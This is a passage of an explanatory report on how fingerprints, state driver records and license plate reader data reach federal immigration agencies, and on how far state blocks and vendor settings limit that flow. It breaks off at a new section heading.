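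The FBI controlled which prints went on to DHS. To add a county to the program, FBI staff marked the code that identifies the county's terminal, and the FBI forwarded only prints from marked terminals. For more than four years, it routinely ran only the ordinary criminal check on prints from every other county, which is what the dissenting states wanted. The lawyers wrote that ICE and the FBI had agreed to end this in 2013 and forward everyone's prints. The technology was ready in 2010, but the agencies chose to wait for policy reasons and to make sure they had the staff and money.

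### The states that tried to leave

For the first two years of Secure Communities, ICE gave states good reason to think they could refuse to take part. It signed an agreement with each state, using a template from earlier programs such as 287(g), which really were voluntary. *Communication Regarding Participation in Secure Communities* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2012) reports that all 42 agreements its investigators read let either side cancel on 30 days' notice. It also counts seven versions of the federal position on whether participation was mandatory.

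| Date | Where the position appeared | What a county or state could do |
|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | ICE question-and-answer sheet | Stay out. ICE requires nobody to join |
| March 2010 | ICE press guidance | Join by 2013, under a mandate from Congress that ICE did not name, or arrange with the state not to send prints to the Justice Department |
| April 2010 | ICE question-and-answer sheet | Decline to receive the immigration result, which ICE gets anyway |
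| July 2010 | ICE email to a congressman's office | Join fully, join without receiving results, or wait until 2013 |
| August 2010 | ICE's *Setting the Record Straight* | Object in writing, after which ICE might change the start date or drop the county from the plan |
| September 2010 | Letter from the DHS secretary | Stay out by notifying ICE and the state, then report suspected "criminal aliens" to ICE directly |
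| October 2010 | Draft analysis by ICE's lawyers | Nothing after 2013, when taking part becomes mandatory |

In November 2009, ICE's program office drafted a memo asking the agency's director to settle what "voluntary" meant. Senior officials later told the investigators that they had not understood the memo. They did not ask the program office to explain it, and they never sent it to the director.

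In April 2011 Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, suspecting that ICE had deliberately misled people, asked for an investigation. She quoted an internal email from August 2009 in which an ICE official wrote that the program would remain voluntary "until such time as localities begin to push back on participation". The investigators found no evidence that ICE had misled anyone on purpose, but concluded that it had misinformed and confused the public and the states. The email does suggest that at least one official expected participation to stay voluntary only until localities tried to decline.

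Illinois was the first state to resist Secure Communities, when Governor Pat Quinn wrote to ICE in May 2011 that the state was leaving the program. His letter, quoted in Waslin's *More States Voice Disapproval Over ICE's Secure Communities Program* (2011), relied on the state's own agreement, which gave the program's purpose as removing people "convicted of serious criminal offenses". Quinn was right that the program was removing many others, as ICE's statistics showed. About two in ten people deported from Illinois through it had no criminal record, compared with three in ten nationally, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Deportation Record Has States Reconsidering Secure Communities* (2011).

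Governor Andrew Cuomo pulled New York out of the program on June 1. ICE had used it to remove 45 people from the state since January, and 80 percent of them had no conviction. Massachusetts also refused, but Boston, which had joined in 2008 and was the only place in the state taking part, stayed in.

A spokesman for the Illinois State Police said the state would no longer be "a conduit for information between the counties and ICE". But ICE didn't need the state to play that role, because Illinois was still sending its prints to the FBI. An ICE spokeswoman quoted in Chappell's *Feds* described the program as "an information sharing partnership between federal agencies". States therefore could not leave it.

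On August 5, 2011, ICE's director, John Morton, canceled all the state agreements, including those with states willing to take part. Morton wrote to governors that once police had voluntarily given prints to the federal government, "no agreement with the state is legally necessary" for one federal agency to pass them to another, according to Feet in 2 Worlds' *Despite State Concerns, U.S. Presses Ahead With Secure Communities*. By January 2013, ICE had turned on the fingerprint check in all 3,181 local jurisdictions nationwide, including every county in the three states that had tried to leave.

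### The laws behind the federal answer

According to *Secure Communities and Privacy*, a history by the privacy group EPIC, Congress funded Secure Communities but never passed a law creating it. ICE's lawyers had to find authority for the program in older laws, and their 2010 memo relied on three.

- 28 U.S.C. 534 tells the attorney general to collect identification and crime records and exchange them with authorized federal officials, among others.
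- 8 U.S.C. 1722, from a border security law that Congress passed in 2002 after the September 11 attacks, requires an "interoperable electronic data system". It must give immigration authorities immediate access to information in federal law enforcement databases that bears on whether someone can enter the country or be deported.
- 42 U.S.C. 14616 sets out a compact under which the FBI and the states that join agree to share criminal history records for purposes that include immigration. Twenty-nine states had joined by July 2010.

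The second law matters most, and ICE cited it again in its 2012 reply to the investigators. It is good authority for the link between the FBI and DHS, because it mentions deportability and leaves the agencies little choice about sharing. But it covers federal databases, and neither it nor the first law orders a state to send fingerprints to anyone. The compact does bind states, but only those that joined, and the lawyers claimed only that a court "may" read it as making the program mandatory for those states.

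In its reply to the investigators, ICE wrote that police "voluntarily submit" prints for a criminal check, and that the program is "mandatory" in that the immigration check then follows automatically. That account of the law is accurate, but it is very different from what ICE told counties in 2009.

The lawyers also conceded that Section 1373 did not help them, since it does not require anyone to take part. They worried more that a local official had to confirm the code for a county's terminal before the FBI activated the county, because the Supreme Court's anti-commandeering cases forbid Congress to force even minor tasks on state officials. They answered that local officials already confirmed those codes regularly for the FBI, and that the two agencies might drop the requirement by 2013 anyway, which would leave a state very little to challenge in court.

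### How many people the system flagged

Between October 27, 2008, and October 31, 2009, jails in the program submitted 988,445 sets of prints, and 118,890 of them, about one in eight, matched a DHS record, according to ICE's *IDENT/IAFIS Interoperability Monthly Statistics through October 31, 2009* (2009). The yearly number of matches more than tripled between fiscal years 2009 and 2011, to 348,958.

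Some of those matches are the best argument for the program. The inspector general's auditors described a man who fled police after a traffic violation. He had 11 convictions, including drug trafficking and assault, and had served two years for reentering the country illegally. ICE's older programs might have missed him, because ICE often did not learn of people whose minor charges ended without a prison sentence.

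In the first year, 5,880 of the matches, or 5 percent, were for United States citizens. A match meant that DHS had the person's prints on file, and it can have a citizen's prints for innocent reasons. Some of these citizens had immigrated and later become citizens. Others had adopted a child from abroad, joined a program for faster border crossing or applied for an airport job. In those cases the computer matched the right person, and ICE staff then had to notice that the person was a citizen.

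The auditors' work suggests that ICE usually recognized citizens. In a random sample of 766 cases from fiscal 2011, 88 involved citizens, and ICE had not asked a jail to hold any of them. But the auditors relied on ICE's own records, so any citizen ICE had mistaken for a foreigner would not have been among the 88.

A much more alarming number came from *Secure Communities by the Numbers* (Kohli, Markowitz and Chavez 2011), a study from Berkeley's law school, which estimated that ICE had arrested about 3,600 citizens through the program. Of the 375 people in the study's records whom ICE had arrested after a match, six, or 1.6 percent, were citizens. The study applied that percentage to the 226,694 arrests ICE had made through the program by April 2011.

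The estimate is based on only six cases. Even if everything else in it were right, sampling error means the true total could be anywhere from about 1,500 to 8,000. The researchers thought that one of the six had been arrested for a crime, and none of the six had been booked into an ICE detention facility.

In *Secure Communities by the Numbers, Revisited (Part 1 of 3)*, published by the Center for Immigration Studies, Vaughan and Reasoner (2011) reviewed the six cases using the same data from ICE. ICE had issued no detainers or deportation papers for any of them. An unnamed ICE source told them that border officers had stopped four of the six, three for smuggling and one on a felony warrant. The other two were naturalized citizens in a state prison, whom ICE had screened and then left alone. Vaughan and Reasoner said they could not vouch for this account. If it is true, the estimate has no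 remaining support.

They also objected that the Berkeley team had cut a random sample of 1,650 matches to 375. This objection is weaker because most of the people dropped had no ICE record, and a study of arrests has to look at people who were arrested.

Neither side was neutral, since Markowitz directed a law clinic that had sued ICE for the data and the Center for Immigration Studies wanted more enforcement. Morton denied that ICE knowingly arrested citizens, according to PBS's *New Secure Communities Study Reveals Troubling Data*. Five years later, *Some citizens face immigration arrests because of weak legal protections, experts say* (Kuang, 2016) still reported the 3,600 figure.

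The program led jails to hold some citizens, but nobody knows how many. In 2011, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups identified four in Los Angeles County. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Immigration enforcement snares citizens in L.A. County, group says*, police had arrested them for offenses such as shoplifting, and the jail kept them for extra days because immigration authorities asked it to.

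### From the fingerprint to the jail door

Mistakes like these put the county at risk as well as ICE, because the county runs the jail. They also drew attention to the last step in the process, which ICE could not carry out without the sheriff.

San Francisco's sheriff, Michael Hennessey, tried to leave the program in 2010, but ICE refused. His department had reported felons to ICE for more than a decade, but he did not think anyone should be deported over a traffic ticket or an unlicensed tamale cart. In 2011 he said he would release low-level offenders rather than hold them for ICE. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, voted that September to stop holding people on detainers.

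California changed course in the same way. In the spring of 2011, its legislature was considering the TRUST Act, which would have let counties opt out of the fingerprint program. The version Governor Jerry Brown signed in 2013 had no opt-out. Instead, it barred jails from holding people on detainers unless they had been convicted of, or in some cases charged with, certain crimes.

In 2011, ICE officials were still telling reporters that federal law required jails to honor detainers. In the spring of 2014, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that a detainer is only a request. A month later, a federal judge in Oregon ruled that Clackamas County had violated a woman's constitutional rights by holding her on a detainer without probable cause. Counties now risked being sued if they honored detainers, and many stopped honoring them.

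The effect is hard to measure from detainer numbers. TRAC's *Immigration Detainers Decline 39 Percent Since FY 2012*, from a research center at Syracuse University, counts the requests ICE sent, not the ones jails refused. In December 2012, ICE had also narrowed its rules on when to send them. Still, DHS cited the growing number of places that declined detainers as one reason for its fiscal 2014 enforcement results.

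### Ended, restored and still running

In November 2014 the secretary of homeland security, Jeh Johnson, ended Secure Communities, citing the court rulings and the refusals by governors, mayors and police. Its replacement, the Priority Enforcement Program, focused on people convicted of listed crimes. In most cases ICE would ask a jail to say when it was releasing someone, instead of asking it to hold the person longer. But jails still sent prints to the FBI, and the FBI still sent them to DHS, so the refusals had not reduced the information ICE received.

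President Trump restored Secure Communities by executive order in January 2017. ICE also began attaching a warrant to each detainer, signed by an immigration officer rather than a judge. That year Texas passed a law requiring its jails to honor detainers, and California passed one limiting when jails could tell ICE about a release. President Biden revoked Trump's order in 2021, and Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025, but the fingerprint link stayed in operation throughout.

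The disputes of 2025 and 2026 have been about custody too. The Laken Riley Act, which Trump signed in January 2025, requires DHS to issue detainers for many people without legal status who are arrested for theft or shoplifting, among other crimes, but it doesn't require jails to honor them. (Elena entered on a visa, so it probably doesn't cover her.) New York's 2026 limits on its local police also don't change the fingerprint link. When federal officials accuse sanctuary states of hiding people in their jails, ICE generally already knows the people are there. The officials usually mean that a jail ignored a detainer or would not give a release date.

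### What the case does for each view

Supporters of sharing can point out that Secure Communities worked as designed and cost counties little. Of 37 local agencies that auditors asked about added jail costs, 31 reported none and six could not estimate theirs. These points carry less weight if the program did not make people safer, and studies have found little effect on crime rates. ICE's experience also suggests that data is not the main thing it needs. By 2013 it was receiving the fingerprints of nearly everyone booked into jail, but it still complained that it could not take custody of people held there.

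Fingerprints are a good example for supporters of purpose limits of records moving to a new use, since police take them to learn who someone is and whether they are wanted. But the change was less sudden than it looks, because the permitted uses were broad on paper long before ICE relied on them. A 1999 FBI notice already allowed the bureau to share prints with federal agencies for "a compatible civil law enforcement function", and the 2002 law pointed toward deportation. The agreements with states were narrower, and ICE did not keep to them. If ICE had deported only people convicted of serious crimes, there would be much less to object to.

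For supporters of state control, this is the clearest case of a state losing its power over a record once it hands over a copy. They should be careful not to conclude too much from it, because the states had a choice. They could have stopped sending prints to the FBI, but every one of them decided it would lose too much by doing so. Supporters of sharing can reasonably call that consent, though the terms changed after the states had come to depend on the arrangement.

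The case is also weak evidence that the technology makes state control impossible. The FBI sorted prints by county until 2013, and a president or Congress could tell it to resume, which would let a state request only a criminal check. The 2002 law might prevent a president from doing this, but Congress could amend it. Until then, the surest way to keep someone's prints from ICE is not to take them. Austin, Texas, whose local jails must honor detainers, told its police in 2018 to avoid arresting people for minor offenses when a ticket would do.

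## Can a state close its driver records to one agency?

A state can refuse one agency's automatic searches, but the agency often gets the records anyway. States have more control over driver records than over fingerprints, because the main file stays on a state computer and the state decides which searches that computer answers. At least five states have used this control to refuse ICE. In Washington State, agents who were refused often repeated the search under another agency's code.

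### What a query contains

On November 16, 2025, ICE officers in Gresham, Oregon, saw a man from Washington leave a Latino grocery store and ran his license plate through Nlets. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights obtained the Washington State Patrol's log of the exchange. The incoming message includes the agency's nine-character code and the letters RQ, for "registration query". The reply includes the Department of Licensing's code and the owner's personal details. Both are timestamped 9:48:56 a.m. ICE looked up the owner's name in its own databases, decided that he had no permission to be in the country, and arrested him.

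The FBI issues the agency codes. The first two characters stand for a state, and the next three for a county or a federal agency. The code on the Gresham query began with "CAICE", for California and ICE, but the message included no reason for the search.

RQ is one of 68 "message keys", each of which requests a particular kind of record. The computer responds without a state employee reading the query first. Officers can look up a driver by license number or, in some states, by name and birth date. Other keys return any police files on a vehicle's owner, which can include civil warrants that ICE has entered in the FBI's crime database. Some keys cover snowmobiles and railroad crossings.

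Nlets handled more than 290 million motor vehicle queries in the year to October 2025, according to its figures, which Senator Wyden's office published. ICE sent 292,114 of them, and its criminal investigations branch, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), sent 605,116. Police generally search their own state's driver records without using Nlets, so the total mostly covers federal and out-of-state searches. Forty-one states share license photographs through Nlets, and this sharing could matter more if agents run face recognition on the photographs.

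Washington State received 2,671,776 federal queries from January through November 2025, almost three times the number that ICE and HSI together sent to all states in the year to October. Other agencies must therefore have sent most of the queries Washington received.

### From the plate to the arrest

The University of Washington Center for Human Rights compared ICE's arrest records with the State Patrol's logs to trace the roadside searches that agents have described in court.

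On October 7, 2025, a team of ICE and CBP officers came across a Ford truck in Seattle. Someone ran its plate at 7:09 a.m., and DHS databases had records of earlier immigration encounters with the owner. At about 7:45 a man who fit the owner's description got into the truck. The team followed him, stopped him near a shopping mall and took him into custody.

The logs also show that a state that blocks only ICE can miss searches that lead to arrests involving ICE. In eight of the first nine cases the researchers confirmed, the query carried a CBP code, even though ICE officers took part in several of the arrests. ICE's record of a September 20 arrest attributes the search to ICE's deportation office in Seattle, but the State Patrol's log lists it under CBP. Blocking ICE's codes would have stopped only one of the nine queries, the one from Gresham.

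### How a state sets a block

The state police, or whichever agency runs the state's connection to Nlets, can set its computer to block queries from particular agency codes. States filter queries by agency because they cannot do so by purpose.

Washington had already tried restricting searches by purpose on a separate system that its licensing department lets outside agencies search under contract. ICE's deportation branch searched that system more than 100,000 times between 2016 and 2018. After the 2018 scandal over emailed records, the department ended its contracts with four federal offices and added a ban on immigration use to all its other contracts. ICE still used the system for immigration arrests in 2025. Adding a field for the reason to Nlets queries would have the same weakness, because federal officers face no serious legal penalty for entering a false reason.

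The department closed the accounts of both ICE branches on August 27, 2025, but agents could still get the same records through Nlets. The state began refusing the deportation branch's Nlets requests on November 19, a week after the letter from Senator Wyden and his colleagues credited Washington with already doing so. The Gresham query went through during that week.

In early November 2025, Nlets knew of four states that refused ICE access to their driver records, and Oregon was working on a block. The table lists those four states and Washington.

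| State | Whose queries it refuses | Basis or exception |
|---|---|---|
| New York | ICE and CBP | Green Light Law of 2019, unless ICE or CBP has a court order or a judge's warrant |
| Minnesota | ICE | 2023 driver's license law, unless a court orders the release |
| Massachusetts | ICE | State regulation, unless ICE has a judge's warrant |
| Illinois | ICE | In force by November 2025 |
| Washington | ICE's deportation branch, then HSI from January 2026 | 2019 law against helping with civil immigration enforcement |

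### What happened after the blocks

In October 2026 Marcos published a comparison of Washington, New York, Maryland and Minnesota. The activist news site Through the Static quotes much of it in *UWCHR examines DMV-to-DHS pipeline in four states and highlights four loopholes* (2026). When Washington refuses a query, the agent receives a message that the state prohibits such use of its systems. Agents often then ran the search again under a different agency code. In several cases an ICE team made an arrest after a search under a CBP code. Marcos concluded that ICE officers were either logging in under CBP's codes or asking CBP to run searches for them.

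The UW Center for Human Rights had confirmed nine arrests after plate searches when it first reported in January 2026. Its count rose to 64 by late July, 356 on October 13 and 406 on November 11, according to the center's running update (2026). By then the researchers had linked 44 agency codes to the searches.

These figures are running totals, so they do not mean that arrests rose sixfold after July. The researchers confirm a case by matching a known arrest to the State Patrol's log for that plate, and the total grows as they learn of more arrests and obtain more logs. Sundberg (2026), in *How ICE Continues to Wield Washington's Own Data*, wrote that the practice had "continued unabated", but the totals can't establish its pace. They do give a minimum. The center's director, Angelina Godoy, told reporters that the 356 cases were "likely only a small fraction" of the real number.

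The Border Patrol disputes that agents pick cars at random. It told RANGE Media, a Spokane news site, that its arrests there came from "targeted, intelligence-driven, enforcement operations". Some arrests fit that description better than others. Officers went to a house in Edmonds in August 2025 looking for a particular man, while in Gresham, according to ICE's own record, officers checked vehicles that were moving near someone else's location.

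Marcos found evidence that Maryland and Washington had shared data through Nlets in violation of their own laws, and no sign that anyone had been penalized. The results for Minnesota and New York appear better, but the two states' laws cover different agencies. Minnesota's law names only ICE, so the state could legally answer a query from a Border Patrol agent on the same arrest team as ICE officers. New York's law covers both agencies, so it is the better test of whether a block can work.

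### Ways around a block

Washington could close its largest gap by refusing CBP's requests for driver records. It still answers requests from the Border Patrol, the part of CBP whose agent noticed Elena's car. In July 2025, the licensing department gave a practical reason for continuing to answer CBP. Washington issues Enhanced Driver's Licenses, which citizens can use in place of a passport at the Canadian border, and CBP checks them through Nlets. The department warned that if the system were shut off, some people could be stranded in Canada.

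That is a real drawback, but New York also issues Enhanced licenses, and its program has continued while CBP is blocked. The researchers also proposed a new message key that would search only Enhanced licenses. People without legal status cannot get these licenses, so agents could use the key to check travelers at the border but not to look up Elena. Somebody would have to pay for the change, and Nlets and CBP would have to adopt it.

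Closing that gap would leave several others:

- **Other federal agencies.** Agents from outside DHS now work on immigration too, but their agencies also have many criminal cases that need driver records.
- **Police in other states.** A state that refuses ICE still answers thousands of other departments, any of which can run a plate for an ICE officer. New York warned police agencies that they would lose access if they passed its data to ICE or CBP, and an officer who does so can face felony charges. Washington has no comparable penalty.
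- **Searches without a plate.** Twenty states and the District of Columbia answer queries that give only a name and birth date. A state can turn that key off, but a license number bought from a broker would still work.
- **The brokers themselves.** In 2025 Washington's licensing department had data contracts with Experian and 13 other companies. The contracts strictly limit use for immigration enforcement, but Experian also has a contract with ICE, and the state would need some way to check what the company passes on.

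Washington State blocks only the codes it lists, so a code it has not yet connected to immigration arrests keeps working. It could instead accept only approved codes. That would probably stop most switching between codes, but it would also cut off federal investigators until the state had reviewed each office.

The state might also require a judge's warrant for civil immigration requests. Governor Bob Ferguson's office told reporters in October 2026 that it was studying whether this would be lawful, according to OPB's *New UW report shows how feds gather Washington driver data* (2026). The office knew of no state that required a warrant for every federal search of driver data. The state would also need to identify which requests are for civil immigration cases, which it could do only by making agencies submit their requests to a person.

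### New York's Green Light Law in court

New York's block is the broadest of these, and the one the federal government has tried hardest to end. DHS (2020) filed its internal records on the New York law in federal court. In a December 30, 2019 memo, CBP reported that the law had cut off its access through Nlets to the state's DMV records, including data on identity documents.

DHS responded by briefly barring New Yorkers from applying to its Trusted Traveler programs, which speed approved people through border checks. Federal officials later admitted in court that they had made false statements about the law's effects, and they let New Yorkers apply again.

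In its 2025 lawsuit, the Justice Department argued that federal immigration law preempts the Green Light Law, that the state was unlawfully regulating the federal government, and that the law discriminated against immigration authorities by singling them out. Judge Anne Nardacci of the federal district court in Albany rejected all three claims and dismissed the case on December 23, 2025 (Reuters, *US judge tosses Trump challenge to New York immigration-related law*, 2025).

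On preemption, Nardacci ruled that a law is not invalid merely because it might upset federal enforcement priorities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of New York*. On the claim that the law regulates the federal government, Nardacci wrote that the disputed provisions control what "state officials" do with the state's own information, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s ‘Green Light Law’ Survives Constitutional Challenge* (2025).

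This reasoning fits a block on Nlets queries well, because a state that refuses to answer is controlling its own computer. It fits New York's rules for people who have already received its data less well. After the ruling, CityLand's *‘Green Light Law’ Upheld But New Potential Roadblock Appears* reported that it was unclear whether the Justice Department would appeal.

The decision also doesn't bind judges in other districts, so a state that copies New York could face the same suit and get a different result. The department is already appealing a Virginia judge's order that protects the commercial drivers' index, according to Law360's *DOJ Seeks To Pause Order Blocking Demand For Driver Data*.

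### The plan to link Nlets to SAVE

A block on ICE and CBP may not cover every part of DHS. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for visas, green cards and citizenship, is also a member of Nlets. It runs the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) program, which government agencies use to check whether a person is a citizen or has legal immigration status.

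In a federal notice of October 31, 2025, DHS announced a plan to connect SAVE to Nlets to "check and confirm identity information". USCIS had been interested since May, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported: DHS accesses state DMV records*, and saw Nlets as a simpler way to reach driver records than connecting to each of 50 state databases.

A privacy advocate quoted in Kiowa County Press' *Homeland Security wants state driver's license data* feared "mass extraction of driver's license information". Nlets does not allow bulk downloads, which partly addresses that concern. But a program could still collect a great many records by querying one person at a time, and a state might not notice until after many queries.

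States have the same power over this link as over ICE's queries. But officials who have blocked only ICE and CBP may need to decide separately whether to block USCIS. New York's law covers agencies that "primarily" enforce immigration law, and lawyers could dispute whether that includes USCIS, which mostly handles applications. The tracking project lists no later federal action on the plan.

### Do blocks get in the way of criminal cases?

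Police and federal officials object that blocking an agency stops its work on criminal cases as well as civil ones. Ferguson's office gave a similar reason for Washington not going further, saying it wanted to protect personal data "without compromising legitimate law enforcement investigations of criminal acts", The Spokesman-Review reported.

The Nlets figures partly support the objection. HSI, which investigates smuggling and trafficking, sent about twice as many queries as the rest of ICE, and blocking HSI would stop those queries whatever the case. But ICE's arrest records show that HSI agents were on several of the teams that arrested Washington drivers, so if HSI stayed connected, its access could still be used for civil arrests.

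Wyden and his colleagues reply that state employees could review a blocked agency's requests. ICE and HSI together sent about 2,500 queries a day nationwide, or roughly 50 per state, which a small office could read. Washington received about 8,000 federal queries a day from all agencies, too many for any office to read one at a time. Human review therefore looks workable for ICE but not for CBP, unless the state first separates out the border checks.

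Review also takes time. An agent who wants to know who owns a car before approaching it at two in the morning cannot wait for an office to open, and an emergency line would need staff. New York could help show whether such delays have hurt investigations, since its block is almost seven years old. Officials could count the criminal requests the state received from ICE and CBP, measure how long each answer took, and check whether any case failed because of the delay.

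### What would prove that a block works

Total arrests do not show whether Washington's block on ICE's deportation branch worked. *State data is being used by federal officials* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that ICE arrested 1,405 people in the state in June and July 2026, more than double the number in the same months of 2025. By then the state had been refusing the branch access to its driver records for over six months. But ICE was making many more arrests in general, and there might have been even more in Washington without the block.

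A fair test needs records of individual arrests that show the date, the place and how agents found the person. The UW Center for Human Rights published some of this information in *New Data on PNW Immigration Enforcement Reveal Powerful Surge in Late 2025*, using data from the forms ICE filled in after arrests in Washington, Oregon and Alaska from 2022 through 2025. The data, which come from a settlement in a public records lawsuit, stop soon after Washington's first block, so researchers would also need the 2026 forms.

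They would then have to match the forms to the State Patrol's logs, including the queries it refused. The most useful figures would be how often agents who were refused a plate search tried again under another code, and how often they gave up. If most refused searches ended in an arrest anyway, the block would do little more than delay agents by a few minutes. If agents usually moved on, it would be protecting people the current count misses, because the researchers count only searches that succeeded.

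Researchers should also compare roadside arrests in states that block only ICE, states that block both ICE and CBP, and states that block neither, before and after each change. They would also need to track arrests at homes, courthouses and jails, because agents who lose access to plate records may find people another way. A block could then work as designed without reducing the number of arrests.

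## Do local limits on license plate data survive a national search network?

Local limits on license plate data often fail when a city opens its cameras to police in other states, because those officers follow their own states' laws. The limits have held up much better in cities that share only within their own state. One state office decides which agency codes can retrieve driver records, but each police department, campus or school district decides who can search its own plate reader data, and many misunderstood the settings they had chosen.

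### From a passing car to a national search

Flock Safety dominates the market for license plate readers. By late 2025 it had more than 80,000 cameras in 49 states. Its software turns each photograph into a searchable record of the plate, make, model and color, which Flock keeps in a central database for 30 days by default.

Besides finding a car by its plate or appearance, the software can reportedly flag repeat visitors to an area, find vehicles that often appear near one another, and list the vehicles that visited several places of interest.

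Flock calls each customer's cameras and software a network. The customer can choose among several levels of sharing:

- **None.** Only the customer's own staff can search its cameras.
- **One-to-one.** The customer names particular agencies that may search.
- **Statewide or by distance.** Police in the same state, or within a set radius, may search.
- **National.** Police across the country may search. A department joins by checking one box in its settings.

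Flock's private customers, such as Home Depot, Lowe's and shopping mall owners, can share their images with police, although Flock says these customers cannot search police cameras. A hardware store can therefore record Elena's car and share the sighting with police, whatever her city has decided about its own cameras.

An officer can run one search across every network open to their department, which may be far more networks than the department realizes. The police in Renton, Washington, had a list of 91 organizations that shared data with them, but their own logs recorded searches of as many as 6,511 networks.

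The officer has to enter a reason, but nobody in the city that owns the camera approves the search before the results come back. The city's police made their decision months earlier, when someone checked the box. Washington's 2019 law governs what Washington agencies may do with their own equipment, and it gives the state little control over a Florida officer who types in Elena's plate.

### What the search logs showed

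Flock gives each customer a log of outside searches of its cameras. A national search appears in the log of every network it covers, so one small town's log can show searches by police across the country.

The first evidence obtained this way came from Danville, Illinois, in May 2025. Researchers got the police department's log through a public records request, and 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported more than 4,000 searches that police had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. Officers had given reasons such as "ICE+ERO", which refers to ICE's deportation branch, and "illegal immigration". The total is imprecise because it includes searches whose purpose the reporters could not confirm. Searches that mentioned ICE appeared under both President Biden and President Trump, but all those that gave "immigration" as the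 reason came after Trump took office.

The University of Washington Center for Human Rights then obtained records from 35 agencies in its own state. At least eight had opened their cameras to the Border Patrol directly. The Border Patrol had also searched the cameras of at least ten others that had not explicitly given it access. The logs also contained thousands of side-door searches by police elsewhere. In a few cases Washington's own officers had helped. For example, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks in May 2025 and gave the reason as "ICE".

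#### The Border Patrol's undisclosed access

The Border Patrol's searches came through a trial program that gave its parent agency, CBP, direct access to Flock. The Denver television station 9News reported the arrangement in August 2025. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had previously denied that the company had federal contracts. In *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Langley, 2025), he admitted that Flock had run trials with CBP and with HSI, ICE's criminal investigations branch, and that it had not created separate permissions for federal users.

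Flock later published dates for the CBP trial, May 9 to August 24, 2025, and the Border Patrol's searches in the Washington logs begin and end on those dates. Miller (2025), in *Giannoulias*, collected press reports that included figures from the police log in Boulder, Colorado. The log recorded at least 118 CBP searches in one month, each covering at least 82,000 cameras.

It is still disputed whether the ten Washington departments had allowed the Border Patrol to search their license plate data. Flock insists that it has no back door. The researchers could not see whether each department had checked the box for national sharing. If the departments had, both sides could be partly right, because the departments would have agreed to share with police nationwide and Flock would then have added a federal immigration agency to that group without making this clear.

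#### The Illinois audit

Since 2023, Illinois law had barred operators of plate readers from sharing data to enforce immigration or abortion laws, according to Capitol News Illinois. In the summer of 2025, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias audited a sample of 12 police agencies and found that CBP had searched data from Illinois cameras. Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law* reports that he ordered Flock to cut off the access.

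Giannoulias called the sharing a clear violation, but the public evidence did not clearly show one. Whether the sharing was illegal depends on the purpose of the search, and Giannoulias did not say that CBP had been looking for immigrants. A Flock representative told Illinois Times that CBP might have been investigating human trafficking. A state would not have to prove the purpose of a search if its law banned sharing with the agency altogether.

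Within weeks, Giannoulias's office found a second leak. Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data* reports that police in the Chicago suburb of Forest Park had been sharing plate data with CBP through a system from Motorola Solutions, a competitor of Flock. Motorola worked with immigration agencies before Flock did. Stanley (2025), in *I’m Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, recalls that ICE was using a Motorola plate reader system in 2019.

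### A Texas search for a woman who had an abortion

Two states can come into conflict over plate data without federal involvement. On May 9, 2025, someone at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched Flock's national network, giving the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The search covered more than 83,000 cameras, according to a letter to Flock's chief executive from two members of Congress (Garcia and Krishnamoorthi 2025). The cameras searched included some in Yakima and Prosser, Washington, and in Mount Prospect, Illinois. Washington and Illinois protect abortion, while Texas bans nearly all abortions.

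People disagree about the purpose of the search. By one account, the woman was missing and her family feared for her health after she ended the pregnancy herself. In a statement to ABC7 Chicago (*License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*), Flock disputed claims that anyone had used its system to prosecute a woman over an abortion. In October 2025, however, reporters found that Texas officers had considered charging her.

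Whichever account is right, Washington and Illinois had no chance to decide whether to help. Illinois had required police from other states to promise in writing not to use its data for such cases, and Flock had added that promise to its software in June 2024. A year later, the search went through with the word "abortion" in its reason field.

As with the Florida trooper who runs searches for ICE, one state's choice prevailed in another, because someone in Mount Prospect had left the cameras open to searches from other states. Blocking ICE and the Border Patrol would not have stopped the search, so a state that wants to protect its residents must also limit what it shares with other states.

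### The company's case and its safeguards

Langley defended the system in June 2025, saying of data sharing, "It is a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) expands on this argument. The company says that each customer owns its data, chooses who may search it and can withdraw permission at any time, and that Flock has no contract with ICE. It also argues that it cannot override a community that wants to work with federal agents.

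Some customers knowingly allowed outside searches. In Indiana, reporters told the sheriff of Vanderburgh County and the police chief of Evansville that officers in Florida and Texas were searching the sheriff's cameras for immigration cases. Both declined to restrict outside access, citing the need to fight crime that crosses county and state lines. A private company would have no obvious right to overrule them.

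The argument is weaker for customers who did not know what they had chosen. Officials in several California cities learned only afterward that their cameras had been open to police nationwide, which state law forbids. Flock Safety admitted in *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California* (2026) that out-of-state police had had access to some California agencies' cameras, including Ventura County's. In some cases the company could not find out why, because it had kept too few records of changes to the settings. A city does not really control a setting if neither it nor the company can find out who changed it.

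Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, said in the same announcement that vendors "must play a more active role" in helping customers obey state law. By then the company had made several changes.

| Date | Change | Searches it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Turned off national search for California agencies | Direct searches of California cameras by police elsewhere through the national tool |
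| June to August 2025 | Added filters that block immigration searches of cameras in Illinois and Colorado, then California, New Jersey, Oregon, Vermont and Washington | Searches whose stated reason contains a blocked word |
| August 2025 | Removed federal agencies from statewide and national search | Federal searches, unless a department has approved that agency by name |
| December 2025 | Required an offense type from a standard list for every search | None directly. The list is meant to make logs easier to check |
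| January 2026 | Added one switch that turns off all federal sharing | Searches from federal agencies' own accounts |

Flock also offered the immigration filter to agencies in every state from November 2025, and similar filters for searches about reproductive care. In August 2026 it announced further auditing controls, this time in response to police misuse (Duffy, 2026, *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*).

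Most of the evidence from Washington and Illinois predates these changes and can't show whether they work, so later logs are a better test.

### What got through afterward

#### San Francisco

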